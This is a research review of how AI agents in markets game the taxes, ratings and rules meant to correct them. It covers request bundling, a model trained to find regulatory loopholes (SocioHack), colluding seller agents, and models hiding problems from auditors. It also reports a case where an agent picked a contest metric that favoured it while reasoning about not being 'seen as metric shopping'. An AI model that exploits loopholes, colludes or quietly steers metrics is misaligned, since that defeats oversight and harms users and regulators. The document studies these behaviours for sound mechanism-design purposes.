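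### Proposals for agent markets

Two papers by researchers at Google DeepMind consider the rules of a whole agent economy, not just single payments. One of them, *Virtual Agent Economies*, proposes giving each user's agent the same starting amount of the currency that agents would bid with. In an ordinary auction, a rich user with a slight preference for a delivery slot can outbid a poor user who badly needs it. With equal budgets, an agent that spends heavily on the slot has less left for everything else, so its bid better reflects how much the user cares. The paper also suggests "mission economies", markets that reward agents for progress towards a public goal.

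The second paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), addresses the worry that many limited agents could together become as capable as a person at almost any task, without any developer planning or testing the result. It proposes four layers of protection: market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would be insulated from the open internet and the ordinary financial system. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check certain outputs, such as payments, before they took effect.

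The layers work well together only if they fail for different reasons. If each layer missed one attack in ten and the failures were independent, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But if every layer relied on the same language model to recognise an attack, they might all miss the same one in ten. Human checks also take time, so an insulated market would lose some of the speed that makes agents useful.

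The proposals include a fee for polluting shared data, which is a corrective tax. Suppose an agent posts a batch of worthless product reviews on a site that 200 other agents use to choose suppliers, and the resulting mistakes cost each of them 5 cents. The right fee is $10, their total loss. Setting this fee would be much harder than taxing requests to a server, because somebody would have to work out which reviews were worthless and which bad purchases they caused.

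Both papers make proposals but don't test them. The closest experiment tests something simpler, whether rules need enforcement. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had pairs of language-model sellers compete in the kind of market where Lin and colleagues had seen agents divide the products between them. Some sellers had no special rules, others had a written ban on collusion in their prompts, and a third group faced public rules with penalties that a separate system applied whenever it found evidence of coordination.

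The written ban on collusion made no reliable difference. Enforcing it with penalties cut severe collusion from 45 of 90 runs to 5 of 90, but in a simulated market where the enforcer could see every quantity the sellers chose. A regulator of real shops would usually have to infer collusion from prices, which can look much the same when sellers are colluding and when they are only watching each other closely.

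## Can agents game the rules meant to correct them?

The corrective tax in the shared-service model works because every request slows the service by the same amount, so the number of requests measures the harm. Once each request costs 48, agents have a reason to put more work into each one, and the count stops tracking the slowdown. Every tax, rating or standard has this weakness because it acts on a measurement of harm, and Goodhart's law applies to that measurement as much as to income.

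### Fewer, heavier requests

Suppose an agent can ask about several products in one request. Each question puts the same load on the server as before and earns the agent 120 minus the total number of questions, but the designer still charges 48 per request, so an agent that packs two questions into each request pays only 24 per question. If every agent packs k questions into a request, each sends 20 − 8/k questions in equilibrium.

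| Questions per request | Requests counted | Questions the server handles | Group income, including tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 90 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 96 | 2,304 |

When each request contains two questions, the count is 40, below the target of 60, but the true load is 80. A designer who trusted the count might decide that the charge was too high and cut it.

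The designer could instead charge per token of text, but then whoever reports the token count may have a reason to misreport it. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a way to catch companies that misreport token counts when billing customers for using a model. An auditor sends randomly chosen prompts until the evidence of misreporting is strong enough, with at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest company.

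A tax on AI's electricity use can have gaps even when meters are accurate. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) point out that utilities already measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but not how much of it goes to AI. The tax might also push firms to do their computing in another country. Sellers can similarly escape a bad rating by returning under a new name. Lei and colleagues detected an intention to do this in about 63% of their probes.

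### Learning loopholes from a score

An agent can look for loopholes without being told to. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model in SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 recreate real regulations as they stood before amendments closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those planted loopholes into fictional worlds.

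The model reads the rules, its role and the scoring system, then writes a plan. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a hidden list, works out the consequences and computes a score. Training makes high-scoring plans more likely. After each round, the system adds a rule against every successful exploit.

Across the real regulations, the trained model rediscovered an average of 61.25% of the loopholes that amendments had closed. Liu and colleagues compared it with three methods that used the same number of plans without training the model:

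| Share of known loopholes found | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Untrained, all plans written at once | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Untrained, told of each new prohibition | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Untrained, combining and altering its best plans | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |

Training on the score helped the model find loopholes in real regulations, but the untrained model already found more than half of them and did better than the trained one in the fictional worlds. Most of the ability therefore existed before training. The model may have remembered some of the real loopholes, since they were public knowledge. Memory is less likely to explain its success in the fictional worlds, although the planted loopholes there followed familiar patterns.

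Liu and colleagues continued for 100 rounds on five of the real regulations and found 12 to 65 distinct loopholes in each. The highest scores mostly came early, and in four of the five, no plan passed the system's checks in the last round, so the prohibitions did make exploits less profitable. But the model kept finding new loopholes, and later plans often repeated the same basic trick, reworded to comply with the latest ban. Many prohibitions addressed the visible result instead of the underlying trick, much as a ban on two-question requests would still allow three-question ones.

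### Can a language model judge the loopholes?

The researchers also used Gemini to check whether each plan used the same loophole that an amendment had closed. To test its accuracy, they took 100 pairs of plans and amendments, half of which Gemini had labelled as matches. Two people labelled each pair without seeing Gemini's label, and a third settled the 17 pairs on which they disagreed. Gemini's labels matched the final ones on 93 pairs, so its mistakes probably account for only a small part of the 61%. However, a single broad plan can count as many matches. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments.

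People also accepted about 90% of Gemini's translations of plans into actions. In another check, the researchers asked the model they were training which of two plans would score higher, and it was right only 54% of the time. They take this as evidence that the model was exploiting the rules rather than Gemini's preferences. This is moderate evidence at best, because training can push a model towards plans that a scorer rates highly even if the model can't predict the scores when asked.

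None of these checks can show that a plan would work against a real institution. The simulator includes penalties such as suspended accounts, but only the ones its builders thought of. Unless someone has written them in, it can't produce an official who notices an odd pattern or a court that looks past the wording of a rule to its purpose. It also can't show how much money a loophole would cost. Liu and colleagues accept these limits and present their results as evidence that the mechanism exists.

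### Drivers who read the platform's rules

Agents can game a rule more easily if they can read it. An EU directive that member states must put into national law by December 2026 requires platforms to explain to workers, in plain language, how the platforms' automated decisions work. This is somewhat worrying because human ride-hailing drivers have logged off together to create a shortage and raise fares.

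Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated a day in Manhattan with 500 drivers, all run by a cheap language model called Jev and told to maximise their own net income. The platform pays idle drivers to move to other areas. Under a reactive policy, it sends them wherever it has just lost customers for lack of a driver. Under a forecasting policy, it pays only for moves that it expects to bring in more commission than they cost. The table shows what changed when the drivers could read the rules:

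| | Reactive policy | Forecasting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of paid moves accepted | From 22% to 75% | From 19% to 73% |
| Platform's profit | −3.7% | +0.2% |
| Share of passengers served | −0.2 points | +0.3 points |
| Income per driver per day | −$2.80 | +$4.70 |

While the rules were hidden, the drivers turned down most of the offers but often drove to the same places unpaid. Once they understood the rules, they accepted the payments, without manipulating anything. The reactive platform paid $3,400 a day more for moves, and its commission fell by $2,000. Almost half of the extra payments came after 8 p.m., when the platform was still sending drivers to areas that had run short of drivers during the evening rush. Few new customers appeared there by the time the drivers arrived. Recently lost customers were a poor proxy for where drivers would be needed, and the drivers had protected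 the platform from this flaw by ignoring its offers.

The change barely affected passengers, but drivers who followed instructions could lose money. When 100 of the 500 drivers used AI and could read the rules, they earned $7 a day more under the reactive policy than if everyone had obeyed the platform, while the obedient drivers earned almost $3 less. Under the forecasting policy, the AI drivers gained $90 a day and the obedient drivers gained almost $3, because the AI drivers mostly served passengers who would otherwise have gone without a ride.

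The study is only weak evidence that AI drivers won't manipulate fares. The drivers couldn't log off, which ruled out the best-known method, and they had no memory beyond the recent history in their prompts, which made collusion difficult. The platform's loss also depends on the model. In a smaller test with ten drivers, disclosure under the reactive policy lowered the platform's profit with Jev but raised it with Claude Haiku 5.5.

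### Choosing a favourable test

Agents can also influence the choice of measure. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting jobs by asking each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. In several runs with its model Mythos 5, the agents settled the dispute with a performance contest. The agent assigned to Rust expected Rust to win such a contest and looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents lost and conceded, giving up the jobs their users had assigned them.

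Performance is a sensible thing to test, so the contest wasn't a fraud, and it ended the dispute peacefully. But a shop agent with the fastest till could just as easily propose rating all shops by waiting time. An auditor would find every measurement accurate, because the bias lies in the choice of what to measure. The designer can avoid this by having someone without a stake in the result choose the test.

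### Which defences have evidence?

Weak incentives can work better than strong ones when gaming a measure costs agents money. Suppose at most two questions fit into one request, and combining them costs an agent 30. At the full charge of 48, combining saves 48, so every agent does it, and the group makes about 2,530 after paying those costs. At half the charge, combining saves only 24, so no agent does it, and the group makes 3,200. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model gives a similar reason for weak commissions.

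The experimental evidence that weaker incentives reduce gaming is thin. In SocioHack, keeping the model close to its original behaviour during training made little difference. The most effective setting, which made its plans less varied, reduced the share of loopholes found in three regulations from 70% to 57%. Making penalties 20 times larger delayed the first discovery, but the model still found most of the loopholes, because a larger penalty doesn't deter a plan that never triggers it.

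Using several measures at once should help if a trick that improves one of them worsens another or leaves it unchanged. For example, if a designer charges for both requests and text, an agent that bundles its questions into fewer requests still pays for the text. There is little direct evidence for this defence. The closest test is SocioHack, where growing lists of prohibitions reduced the gains from loopholes, but loopholes remained.

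Random audits have better support, although much of it is theoretical. If an agent can save 48 by hiding a request and the designer audits one request in ten, a fine above 480 makes hiding unprofitable on average. But the designer has to choose what to audit without relying too heavily on the agent's own reports. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answers, and checked some of the reports by changing those parts. Each check used only a few trials, so even an honest report could lose points by chance. If auditors focused on the parts a model had called important, the model could avoid losing points by reporting that nothing was important.

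Zhang and colleagues calculated that a perfectly rational reporter would be truthful about only 63% of the parts if audits targeted those where it admitted problems, because it would have an incentive to hide them. Reserving a tenth of the audits for parts chosen regardless of the reports raised the truthful share to about 98%, without any extra audits. Language models also became more truthful after this change when they were shown the payoff of each option, but they adapted much less when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule.

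Liability for outcomes has the most direct evidence from simulated markets. It stopped sellers from leaving problems unsolved in Erlei and Meub's experiment, and optional warranties reduced counterfeit sales in Lei and colleagues' online shop. It is harder to use when a platform sees only complaints. Satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake, so a simple penalty per complaint hurts honest sellers. It may also be too lenient on highly rated sellers, because buyers trust them and check their claims less. Yang and colleagues propose a penalty on a seller's rating that corrects for both problems:

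penalty = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 7.5%).

Here r is the seller's current rating, from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. There is no penalty if the complaint rate is below 7.5%. Above that, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero for the same complaints. Of the rules compared in simulations with four different models, this one gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers. However, the platform has to use its best-behaved sellers to estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints, which works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. That is doubtful in a market where most sellers use models that invent features under pressure.

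Designers can also use agents to look for loopholes before a rule takes effect. SocioHack suggests this could work, since its model found more than half of the loopholes that real institutions later had to close. In a simulation of drug-patent rules, some of the model's discoveries matched reforms that Congress has debated but not passed, though the model may have learned about them in training. Wang and Fielbaum's study is a practical example, since it exposed an expensive flaw in the reactive policy before any real platform had to publish its rules.

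Someone still has to check the results. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) had two models write 72 strategies for avoiding US tax. A tax expert judged that 18 of them worked, including one that appeared to be new. Other models graded a sample of the strategies and often disagreed with the expert. In a separate test, Claude 4 judged 20 of 36 strategies potentially viable, although the researchers had altered all 36 so that they couldn't work. Current models are much stronger and probably judge better, but no study seems to have shown that testing a rule this way makes it harder to exploit once it is in force. The people a rule is meant to restrain can run the same search and continue it after the designer has stopped.
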